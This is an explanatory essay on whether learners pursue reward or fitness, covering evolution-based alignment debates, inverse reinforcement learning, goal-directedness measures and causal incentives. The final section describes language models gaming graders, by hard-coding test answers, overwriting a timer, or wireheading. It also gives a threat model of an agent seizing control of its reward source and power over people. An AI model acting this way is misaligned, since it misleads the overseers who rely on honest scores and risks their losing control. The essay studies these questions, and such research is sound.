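Here h is the complete history of one lifetime, in which learner A uses reward r in an environment drawn at random from some range. F(h) is the fitness of that history, such as the number of offspring, and E is the average over many such lifetimes. The best reward is the candidate that gives the learner the highest average fitness.

One candidate is a reward for fitness itself, for example 1 for each birth and 0 otherwise. Singh and colleagues built a learner for which such a reward was almost useless. The learner is a simulated bird that lives for 10,000 steps in three dead-end corridors. One corridor has a worm at its end, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. Fitness is the number of worms eaten. The bird learns a model of its world and uses it to plan, but it can't see a worm until it reaches the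 worm's location, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked.

| What the bird gets a reward for | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, and doing things it hasn't done recently | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating gets stuck, because its faulty model keeps predicting food in places where it has eaten before. The best reward in the search gives 0.147 for having just eaten and 0.989 × (1 − 1/c) for novelty, where c is the number of steps since the bird last did the same thing in the same situation. Something it hasn't done for ten steps earns about 0.89, six times as much as eating. This keeps the bird moving through the corridors, where it finds more worms.

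This reward is best only for a bird with these limitations. A bird that remembered where it had looked and knew how worms appear could first check the nearest corridor that could hold a worm. If it were rewarded only for eating, it would need fewer than nine steps per worm on average, by a simple count, and would eat about 1,150 worms in a lifetime. The novelty reward would probably hold it back, because it also rewards the bird for walking into a wall that it hasn't walked into lately. Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels made a similar point about people, which Singh and colleagues quote. If people fully understood how the world works, a desire for as many descendants as possible would work better than desires for food and sex, but without that understanding the intermediate desires are worth having.

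In a second experiment, a learner lives on a grid with two boxes, which are empty for the first half of its life. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions and found that the best one made opening a box slightly more attractive than doing nothing while hungry. The learner practised by playing with the empty boxes, so it was ready when food appeared in them. Some other reward functions led it to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but then it didn't stop to eat.

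This supports Collman's claim that reward signals only had to work, since the formula ranks rewards by the fitness they produce in a particular, imperfect learner. But the experiments don't show that animals are poor maximisers, because the simulated learners do try to maximise reward. Programmers also wrote down F and deliberately searched for the best reward. Selection is much less thorough, so animals may have rewards that are far from the best for them.

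### Have humans failed evolution?

A dispute about people also starts from the difference between reward and fitness. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximising fitness. Someone likes sweet things because her ancestors who liked them left more descendants, but she isn't thinking about descendants when she buys a lemonade. The same taste leads her to drink sugar-free lemonade, which would have been no use to her ancestors.

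In 2022 Nate Soares used human evolution to warn about AI, in a passage that *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* quotes at length. Selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which counts a person's effect on the reproduction of relatives as well as their own. Early apes couldn't have reasoned about fitness. Humans eventually could, but they invented condoms rather than start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes. Soares expects an AI's goals to diverge from what it was trained for in the same way once it becomes capable enough.

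Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky repeated the warning in a 2025 book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's thesis is that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. In an online supplement, *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the objection that most people do reproduce. They argue that people care about children, love and family, and perhaps about passing on some of their traits, but not about genes as such. They predict that people would give up their genomes for longer and healthier lives if technology allowed it.

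Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, thinks evolution succeeded in aligning humans. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he measures fitness roughly by the number of copies of a species' genes, and estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence tended to stop animals from behaving in ways that increase their fitness, he would expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that had stopped reproducing, and nobody has found any. He doesn't count childless people as evidence against his view, because many individuals in any species leave no offspring. If too many people stopped wanting children, genes that make people want them would spread.

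A pseudonymous critic, TekhneMakre, replied that selection doesn't favour a large total number of genes. It favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the species suffers. To put numbers on his example, suppose a share p of a population carries a certain gene. Each non-carrier leaves 1.2 − 0.4p offspring, and each carrier leaves 10% more. (To keep it simple, everyone has one parent.) The share of carriers in the next generation is:

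p′ = 1.1p(1.2 − 0.4p) / [(1 + 0.1p)(1.2 − 0.4p)] = 1.1p / (1 + 0.1p)

The harm term, 1.2 − 0.4p, cancels out because it affects carriers and non-carriers equally, so the gene spreads to everyone. The population starts to shrink once about two-thirds of it carry the gene, and eventually shrinks by 12% every generation. Cannell answered that selection between groups can work against such genes, and that humans are doing well on any reasonable measure. He is probably right that humans are not a failure so far by any sensible measure, but TekhneMakre is right that most selection happens within species.

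Cannell's larger argument is that human brains have reshaped the world for thousands of years and the result scores high on fitness, so any misalignment must have been small. But a high score doesn't show that a system has the right aim. The CoinRun agent scored close to the maximum in the training levels even though it was already running for the end of the level rather than for the coin. TekhneMakre adds that technology makes people powerful whatever their goals are, so the spread of their genes may just be a temporary side effect. He judges people's aims by what they do when they have a choice. Few men are keen to donate sperm, for example, and many couples who could raise more children avoid having them.

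*Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, an October 2023 dialogue between TekhneMakre and Cannell, ends with TekhneMakre giving up the word "misaligned" but keeping his argument. He decides that evolution isn't an agent and has no long-run goals for people to thwart. He then distinguishes two relations. An agent is "values-misaligned" if another agent made it and it pursues something that ruins its maker's goals. It is "selection-misaligned" if a process selected strongly for one thing and produced an agent that pursues another. He thinks only the second applies to people and evolution. Cannell still holds that evolution is an optimiser and that its direction is its goal.

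Katja Grace defends humans on different grounds in *Have we really forsaken natural selection*. She suggests that selection acts on more than genes, and favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas, tools and rocks. By that standard, a species that might spread to other galaxies could be doing very well even if its members have few children. Critics replied that selection favours relative fitness, never total existence, and that almost anything would meet such a broad standard, including a universe that had run down completely and then stayed the same forever.

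Another reply to Grace seems more important. Suppose our descendants replace their DNA with some artificial material. They have failed if we describe past selection as favouring genes made of DNA, but succeeded if we describe it as favouring genes made of any material. Both descriptions fit everything that has happened so far, and the writer doubts that either is the correct one. The CoinRun agent's training record was similarly ambiguous, but the researchers could say they had meant the agent to pursue the coin.

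In a 2022 post, Pope counted human values as an inner alignment failure with respect to evolution, but he later rejected the comparison with AI. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues that evolution didn't train people in one environment and then release them into another. Each person's brain starts afresh and learns throughout life from reward signals and errors in its own predictions. Ancient and modern humans therefore result from separate training runs on different experiences, so it isn't surprising that they behave differently. He estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, at two a second, while evolution makes one. None of the brain's updates uses genetic fitness as its objective. He thinks this arrangement makes the "near-total misalignment" between fitness and human values easy to predict, and that no sensible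 AI developer would copy it.

Pope is right about where people's goals come from, but it doesn't follow that people ever aimed at fitness. His distinction explains why a modern couple behaves differently from an ancient one. TekhneMakre claims that neither couple was trying to maximise fitness, which would be true even if the environment had never changed. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that we would have to reject most arguments from precedent if we could learn nothing from a past case once we understood its mechanism and that mechanism didn't carry over directly. That is a fair objection to Pope's strongest wording, but it doesn't show how much we can learn about AI from evolution.

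### Evolution or the genome as the outer objective

Much of this dispute depends on whether the outer objective is fitness, with evolution as the training run, or the genome's reward function, with one lifetime as the training run. Byrnes allows either, and the choice can change whether an animal counts as misaligned.

| Case | Compared with the most fitness available | Compared with the most reward available |
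|---|---|---|
| A couple enjoy sex and use contraception | They fall short | They may be doing well |
| A woman refuses the electrode and raises four children | She may be doing well | She falls short |
| A moth circles a lamp | It falls short | No verdict, because the reflex involves no reward |

We could also combine the two by treating evolution as a designer who writes a reward function to get fitness. Any difference between fitness and the reward would then be an outer misalignment, and any difference between the reward and what a person values would be an inner one. But a mismatch between fitness and reward can't count as a failure on its own, because it can increase fitness. In the worm experiment, the bird ate about 400 times as many worms with a mismatched reward as it did with one that matched fitness exactly. A designer who wanted as much fitness as possible would choose the mismatched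 reward for a learner like that.

A better complaint is that the reward suits the wrong environments. The formula averages over a range of environments, but selection could only work with the ones that ancestors lived in, which had bright skies and scarce sugar, and no lamps or condoms. A reward or reflex that did well there can do badly now, as the moth's reflex does. As before, something is working normally in the wrong surroundings, and this can happen without the animal having a wrong goal.

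### Can selection set a standard without meaning to?

*Fodor's Folly*, a reply to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's criticism of natural selection, objects even to the phrase "selected for", arguing that environments don't select anything and that the phrase implies premeditation. If that were right, the selected-effect theory would have tacitly assumed a designer from the start.

A toy described by the philosopher Elliott Sober in 1984 suggests otherwise. It is a closed tube divided by shelves, with smaller holes in the lower shelves. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. These balls are all green, but they got there because they were small, and a small red ball would have got there too. The toy selects for size and not for colour, even if the child never thinks about either. In the same way, hearts spread because they pump blood and not because they make a sound,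 even though nobody was choosing between these effects.

Selection can therefore supply a limited kind of standard without anyone intending it. We can use it to establish that size mattered and colour didn't, but it doesn't settle every question about how to describe a function, because some descriptions pick out different links in the same chain of causes. For example, the frog's ancestors ate because they snapped at small dark things and because those things were food.

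The selected-effect theory also gives no support to maximum fitness as a standard. It holds that a trait's function is something its ancestors actually did, such as pumping blood or getting the animal fed. No ancestor achieved the highest fitness available to it by some ideal plan, so maximising fitness is an unimplemented incentive and can't be any trait's function. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) argues that fitness can be understood as a measure of how intense selection is, and that the basic theory of evolution doesn't need to mention it. Kaj Sotala made much the same point about people in a 2023 post. Its title, as listed in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, calls genetic fitness a measure of selection strength and "not the selection target".

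The parts of an animal don't always work towards the same end. This is a problem for the view that reproduction is the function of the whole animal because every function contributes to it in the end. Some mice, for example, carry a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype, which disables sperm that lack it. A male with one copy can pass it to more than 90% of his offspring instead of the usual half, while males with two copies are sterile or die before birth. Disabling rival sperm is the t haplotype's function in the selected-effect sense, since that is why it spread, but it would be strange to say that a sterile mouse is functioning as it should.

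The contraceptive pill shows that the standard for judging a part of an organism needn't apply to the whole organism. One function of the ovaries is to release eggs, and the pill usually stops this. If a woman who wasn't taking the pill stopped ovulating, a doctor would look for a disorder. But a woman on the pill is doing what she means to do, and the function of her ovaries gives her no reason to want to ovulate. If she is doing something wrong, it must be by her own standards or someone else's.

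Suppose an engineer copies the moth's reflex into a small drone, and the drone flips over and crashes when it flies over a floodlit car park. She wanted it to stay upright, so she has a fault to fix, even though the drone followed its rule as accurately as a moth does. The moth's crash is bad for the moth, at least if it can suffer or has any interest in staying alive. But the moth isn't misaligned with anyone's intention, because nobody wanted it to fly straight.

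## Can an objective be read off behaviour when nothing in the system computes it?

The engineer whose drone crashed in the car park knows what she built it for, but a stranger with only a recording of its flights would have to guess. The drone's objective might be to stay upright or to keep its back to the light, or it might have no objective.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns a lot of a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the basic theory in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and suggested using it to find out what a natural system is optimising. They described the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, which always includes constant rewards. If every action brings a reward of 5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, every policy has a return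 of 50, so every policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere also makes every policy optimal, so it always solves the inverse problem, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring reward functions under which departing from the observed policy earns less reward. This preference excludes the constant reward, but the method still assumes that the system is choosing as well as it can.

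### Four explanations of one thermostat

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes any biases and mistakes the agent has. An observer sees only π and must infer both p and R.

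A thermostat controls the heater in a room that is always either too cold or too warm. It turns the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm, and does nothing else. Each row of this table lists a reward for each combination of temperature and action, along with a planner that produces exactly this behaviour from those rewards.

| What the thermostat "wants" | Cold, on | Cold, off | Warm, on | Warm, off | How it chooses |
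|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To correct the temperature | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the action with more reward |
| To make the temperature worse | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the action with less reward |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule |
| To burn fuel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes more reward when cold, less when warm |

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build the first three explanations for any policy. The fourth illustrates their more general theorem that, for every policy and every reward, some planner produces the policy from the reward. So the thermostat's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward.

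Watching the thermostat for longer won't help, because all four explanations predict the same behaviour. Changing its surroundings might help more. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose an electrician swaps the heater for a cooler. An ordinary thermostat will keep turning the cooler on when the room is cold, whereas a system that had the goal of correcting the temperature, and understood the change, would stop.

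This is a good way to tell a fixed rule from something more flexible. But a perverse planner with the opposite reward would adapt in the same way, since the two minus signs cancel in any house. We could also write down what an adaptive system does in every house as one long rule, and say that it follows that rule and has no objective. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore think that no number of environments would resolve the ambiguity.

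Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't settle what the agent wants. Simplicity here is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both planner and reward. No pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. Some pairs are only slightly longer than the policy. One follows the policy and wants nothing. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and takes the action with the most reward, as in the first row of the table. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish what an agent wants from the exact opposite.

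Most people would describe a thermostat the way the first row does. Applied to a person, the same recipe implies that she wanted every typing error she ever made. Treating an objective as whatever behaviour results has the same problem. A believable account of a person has to separate her aims from her mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of extra information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the strength of this effect for each person and product. The believable account is therefore likely to be longer than the empty ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it.

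That last step is a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the believable account was the shortest, but only if they already knew which account that was.

Armstrong and Mindermann also mention the possible shortcut of treating people's biases as the best choices for a mind with limited computing power in an ancestral environment. They object that this assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

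People do judge each other's aims, though, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call them "normative assumptions" and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is" without further premises.

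The theorem is only about behaviour, and we usually know more about a system than how it behaves. An old thermostat, for example, contains a strip of metal that bends as it warms up, and nothing that represents comfort or fuel. The strip is evidence for the third row of the table as an account of how the thermostat works. The manual supports the first row as an account of what the thermostat is for, which is a different question, so the two accounts don't conflict.

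The same range of explanations is available for the woman who refuses the electrode. She may be maximising her reward signal with a planner that fails to take electrodes into account, or she may want her dog to be well and be choosing sensibly. To call her refusal a mistake, we have to prefer the first explanation, and her behaviour gives us no reason to do so.

### Tasks that no standard reward captures

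Although too many reward functions fit any single policy, some tasks cannot be captured by any reward function. Many researchers accept the "reward hypothesis", which holds that maximising total reward can express any goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examined this for the standard type of reward function, which scores what is happening now regardless of what happened earlier. One way the paper defines a task is as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function captures such a task if it makes exactly those policies optimal.

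One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Imagine a robot that goes through room A and then room B, and either lights the lamp in each room or leaves it off. Its owner wants exactly one lamp lit and doesn't mind which. Whatever numbers she chooses as rewards, this will be true:

(A on + B off) + (A off + B on) = (A on + B on) + (A off + B off)

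The left side adds up what the two acceptable policies earn, and the right side adds up what the two unacceptable ones earn. If each acceptable policy earned more than either unacceptable one, the left side would be larger, but the two sides are equal because they add up the same four numbers. They remain equal if the reward in room B is discounted.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew tasks at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, they found some tasks that no reward could capture. These were more common when the acceptable policies were less alike.

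The owner could solve the problem by letting the robot see, when it enters room B, whether the lamp in room A is on. The state would then include the relevant history, much as a record of its last ten choices helped the Q-learner. Another solution is to use a reward made up of several numbers, which *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows can capture any set of policies that don't choose at random.

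*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. They always get the same return, so no reward can rank one above the other. An owner might care a great deal about what her rubbish-collecting robot would do if it found the button, but if two robots never reach the button, their returns can't reflect a difference in what they would do with it.

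This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, who start from a single policy, whereas Abel and colleagues start from a set of equally acceptable policies. But it weakens the case for using reward as the standard. A robot that lights exactly one lamp has done everything its owner asked, and if it fails to maximise the reward she wrote down, the fault may lie with the reward.

### Is it an agent or a device?

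Even if behaviour can't prove that a system has a goal, we can ask whether assuming one helps us predict what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in treating something as having beliefs and desires when this is useful for prediction. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned his idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a table of responses to its inputs and an "agent" by a goal that it pursues with some rate of error. If both kinds of description are equally likely to begin with, then:

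P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / [M(agent) + M(device)]

Each M is the average probability that descriptions of that kind give to the observed behaviour.

The test case is a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions treat the triangle as responding only to its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. Each agent description treats it as aiming for one of the balloons. In the table, a lower score means a better fit, and each point is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

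| What the triangle does | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle's straight path to a balloon is more than 900 times as likely under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. The triangle that takes 66 steps also counts as an agent, because a simple device would be unlikely to get there at all. So a system can be far from the maximum and still give good evidence of a goal. A short rule predicts the wall-follower's path much better than any of the four goals does, so its apparent avoidance of walls is not good evidence that it wants to avoid them.

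A system doesn't have to plan to count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that suggests moves in the Go program AlphaGo. The network plays well even without searching ahead. A description of its mechanism would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. Describing the network this way doesn't require it to represent that goal.

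They agree with Dennett that a thermostat is on the borderline, because the rule and the goal are about equally simple to state. We can check this by applying their formulas to the thermostat in the cold or warm room. Suppose there are four possible goals, one for each way of assigning a right action to each state. After ten correct moves, five in each state, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is about 62%. After 100, it is about 93%.

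But much of this certainty comes from giving the device description a separate error rate for each state and the agent description only one. If we give the device a single error rate too, the four rules and the four goals make identical predictions, and the probability stays at 50% however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's assumptions, which is why they call the probability subjective.

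### How much a goal helps to predict

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how strongly behaviour points to a goal instead of sorting systems into two kinds. Their measure is called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. It compares two predictions of what a system will do. The first treats every action as equally likely. The second assumes that the system pursues a certain utility function U with some degree of competence, and is otherwise as random as possible. (A utility function gives each outcome a number, much as reward does.) For a single decision, the second prediction is:

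π(a) = e^(β U(a)) / Σ e^(β U(b))

Here U(a) is the expected utility of action a, and β is the competence. At β = 0 the system acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The score is the average advantage of the second prediction over the first, using whichever β fits best:

score = max over β of E[ln π(a) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions. For several decisions, the advantages are added up.

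In the paper's example, a mouse in the middle of a corridor can see whether cheese is to its left or right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Predicting each move with probability 0.5 gives −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible with two actions.

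A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for wanting it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest giving a minus sign to the score of any system that does worse than chance. That convention would be sensible, but it is also a normative assumption of the type Armstrong and Mindermann described. It assumes that a system is aiming for the outcome it reliably brings about, rather than repeatedly failing to avoid it.

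In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world. Even a system that reached the target as well as possible then scored lower for pursuing it, because more ways of behaving would have done well, and success at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal.

They also prove a result that bears on whether animals pursue reward itself. If a system's actions affect one thing only through another, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate thing as for the final one. Suppose that sitting affects a dog's reward signal only by producing a biscuit. Then the dog scores at least as high for biscuits as for the signal, so watching it sit can never show that it is pursuing the signal instead. An electrode would let the dog affect the signal without getting a biscuit, so we can learn something from experiments with electrodes that we can't learn from ordinary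 training.

The measure depends heavily on what the observer chooses to look at. Any system that doesn't act at random gets the highest possible score for the goal of taking the actions it takes, so MacDermott and colleagues leave actions out of the candidate goals. The score also applies only to the conditions in which the observer watched the system. In the training levels of CoinRun, the agent would score equally well for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes a different measure, which compares how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. This measure also depends on the observer, who chooses the two ways of generating policies.

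Later work disagrees about how much this matters. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent acts on a model of the world and derive limits on how well its past behaviour can predict what it will do in a new environment. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On this view, looking inside the system doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to interpret its internal states.

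*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigated a grid while researchers decoded a map of the grid from its internal activity. They judged its moves against both this map and the real grid. A move toward the wrong square may be a good choice given where the decoded map places the goal.

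I think the 2025 argument is right that no single number measures how goal-directed a system is without making assumptions. But once an observer has specified the variables and the model of behaviour, the score is fixed. For example, a system scores zero for a goal it can't affect, whoever is measuring.

### Incentives that move nobody

These methods begin with what a system does. The causal theory of incentives begins with the environment and asks what an ideal system would do in it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw the situation as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with special symbols for the agent's decision and for the utility it is supposed to maximise. They define two new kinds of incentive:

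- There is a *response incentive* on something if every optimal policy would change its decision in response to changes in it.
- There is an *instrumental control incentive* on something if, under every optimal policy, the decision's effect on that thing makes a difference to the expected utility.

One of their examples is a university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which school an applicant went to, and the school affects their grades. If the program is given the school, every optimal policy may respond to race indirectly, even though the program is not given anyone's race. Gender has no effect on grades in this example, so there is no incentive to respond to it. A program that predicted the same grade for everyone would respond to nothing, but the incentive to respond to race would still exist.

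One example of instrumental control is a program that recommends posts and gets credit for clicks. It can show a user a calm post or an angry one, and the angry one makes her angrier.

| Post shown today | Chance of a click today | Chance of a click tomorrow | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Angry | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The optimal policy is to show the angry post. If the system showed it but her mood stayed as it would have been after the calm post, the system would get only 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 clicks. The angry post's effect on her mood adds 0.3 clicks, so there is an instrumental control incentive on her mood.

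Now suppose the recommender learns only from today's clicks. It shows the calm post, because 0.4 is more than 0.3, and has no tendency to make anyone angry. The incentive still exists, because its definition refers only to optimal policies and not to the recommender the company built. This is what "unimplemented incentive" means in causal terms.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on something only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that thing to the utility. A designer can therefore remove the incentive by breaking the chain. For example, she could base the utility on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions no longer raises the utility. But a diagram can't show how strong an incentive is, and the designer has to know the causes and effects to draw it.

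*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, 2020) criticised an earlier definition for including things that an agent can't bring about. The recommender would benefit if users had held different opinions before they started using it, but it can't change those earlier opinions. Excluding such cases makes the theory a better guide to behaviour, although it still describes only optimal agents.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) deals with agents that are not optimal. It calls an incentive "hidden" when a learner behaves as if it were absent, and warns that changing the learning algorithm or the training regime can reveal it. If the company started training its recommender on two days of clicks, the recommender might begin to show angry posts even though the users, the posts and the company's wish for clicks had not changed.

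### When an unimplemented incentive matters

An incentive that a system doesn't act on can still help predict its later behaviour if something is pushing the system towards acting on it. Training a recommender on two days of clicks would create that pressure, provided that the recommender sometimes tried the angry post. A company could also create it by repeatedly replacing its recommender with whichever version got the most clicks over a week. In both cases the optimal policy suggests how the recommender's behaviour will change, which gives the designer a reason to remove the incentive first. The optimal policy was a poor guide to the behaviour of Vaughan's pigeons, because their learning rule led them away from the maximum reward.

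The incentive is also a fair standard only if someone entitled to set the task wanted as much of that quantity as possible, or if the system had adopted the quantity as its own aim. A fair standard can be a bad prediction. If an electrician wires a thermostat backwards, it will heat a warm room and leave a cold one cold. The owner can fairly say that it should have corrected the temperature, since she bought it for that, but nothing in the thermostat will move it towards doing so. Conversely, an engineer might correctly predict that more training would lead the recommender to make people angry, but she wouldn't say that it was failing at its job until it did, unless she wanted clicks at any cost.

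Some incentives that a system doesn't implement are ones it isn't drifting towards and nobody asked it to follow. Keeping as many pawns as possible is an example for a chess player who doesn't try to do it. The same seems to be true of the woman and her reward signal, as long as she never tries the electrode.

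## Do language models trained on reward pursue reward?

Language models are trained on text about reward before they are trained on reward itself, whereas most people grow up without hearing about reward circuits or stimulating their own with an electrode. In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which includes textbooks on reinforcement learning and stories about machines that crave reward. Developers then train the model on reward, usually a score from a grader. The grader may be a program that runs tests on the model's code or a second model that judges its answers.

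By 2025, language models trained on reward were well known for cheating on coding tasks. For example, a model asked for a sorting function might write code that just returns the expected answers for the three lists used in the tests. Many people thought this refuted Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner nearly agreed, and drafted a post admitting that some of his predictions had failed. He then decided that his essay had never been about this kind of cheating, and published a defence of it instead.

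### Two things called reward hacking

Turner defends his essay by splitting "reward hacking" into two behaviours. In reward optimisation, a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. The other is specification gaming, as with the three memorised answers. He thinks the reward hacking by 2025 models was almost all specification gaming, which his essay never ruled out.

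Some cases are hard to classify as either specification gaming or reward tampering. One model, told to make a function run as fast as possible, overwrote the timer so that it reported a time of zero. In training, the model's code runs, a timer measures it, a scoring program turns the measurement into a number, and the learning rule uses that number to change the network. The memorised answers interfere with the first step, the overwritten timer with the second, and a rewritten reward function with the third. The model was gaming the specification if the timer is an input to the reward function, as a camera would be, and tampering with its reward if the timer is part of that function.

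*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as one type of reward hacking, but argues that it needs a different fix from ordinary cheating. Ordinary cheating calls for better-specified rewards, while wireheading calls for systems that can't get control of their reward signals. For example, a longer list of tests would catch a model that had memorised the answers, but not one that can edit the test results.

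Some readers of Turner's defence doubted that the distinction mattered in practice, because a model in everyday use normally has no reward signal to overwrite. That is true once training has finished, but a model that keeps learning while in use would still have one.

### What Turner withdrew

Turner has given up one argument he made in 2022, that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system began to pursue it early in training, when it wouldn't yet know that reward existed. That argument works for people, but language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He says he hadn't understood pretraining well enough to see this.

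The policy-gradient formula from earlier shows that a habit the model already has can grow quickly, even if it rarely shows up. Suppose that in one attempt out of a hundred, a model considers what its grader will check, and that those attempts earn 0.1 more reward than its average. The push towards this habit is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, about 10,000 times the push towards the robot's button.

Turner has two other reasons for thinking reward optimisation is more likely than he thought in 2022. Models may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward, and may behave that way once they identify themselves as clever AIs. He also thinks it would be easy to produce a reward optimiser on purpose, by instructing or training a model to be one.

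Researchers gave a model made-up documents describing 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring a pointless feature too highly, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. It had learned to please reward models in general, at least as the documents portrayed them, but its trainers had set out to teach it that.

Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't turn a system into a reward optimiser spontaneously. To make this testable, he wrote down what would count against him. The first of his two forecasts comes true only if a credible published result shows a system that meets three conditions:

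- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, in over 70% of cases and across varied tasks.
- The behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended solution is not enough.

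The second forecast also requires evidence that the system didn't get the idea from text it was trained on. Researchers could provide this evidence by reproducing the result in a model that had never seen text about AI, showing that the result persists after removing stereotypes about badly behaved AIs, or tracing it convincingly to reinforcement learning alone.

### Why others expect models to pursue reward

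In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (first released in 2022), Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann gave a reason to expect that models trained on reward will pursue it. A goal can correlate with reward because it matches what the reward is for, such as working code, or because it is tied to how the reward is produced, such as getting the grader to record a high number. Ngo and colleagues call the second problem a fixation on feedback mechanisms. Working code brings reward only in coding tasks, and polite answers only in conversation, but a high number in the grader's record brings reward in every task. A model that understands its own situation could therefore pursue that one goal in all of them.

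The argument doesn't assume that trained systems maximise reward by definition, so Turner's main objection doesn't apply to it. It is weaker as a prediction of what training produces, because a network doesn't always learn a goal that would have worked across all its tasks. It might instead learn many separate habits that together do just as well. Which it learns depends partly on how varied the tasks are, as in the toy model in *Physics of RL*.

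*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises its reward would do best by taking control of whatever issues the reward. The agent would then have a reason to stop people from taking that control back, which could mean acquiring power over them. Bengio and colleagues think this is one way a system could come to act on goals that nobody gave it.

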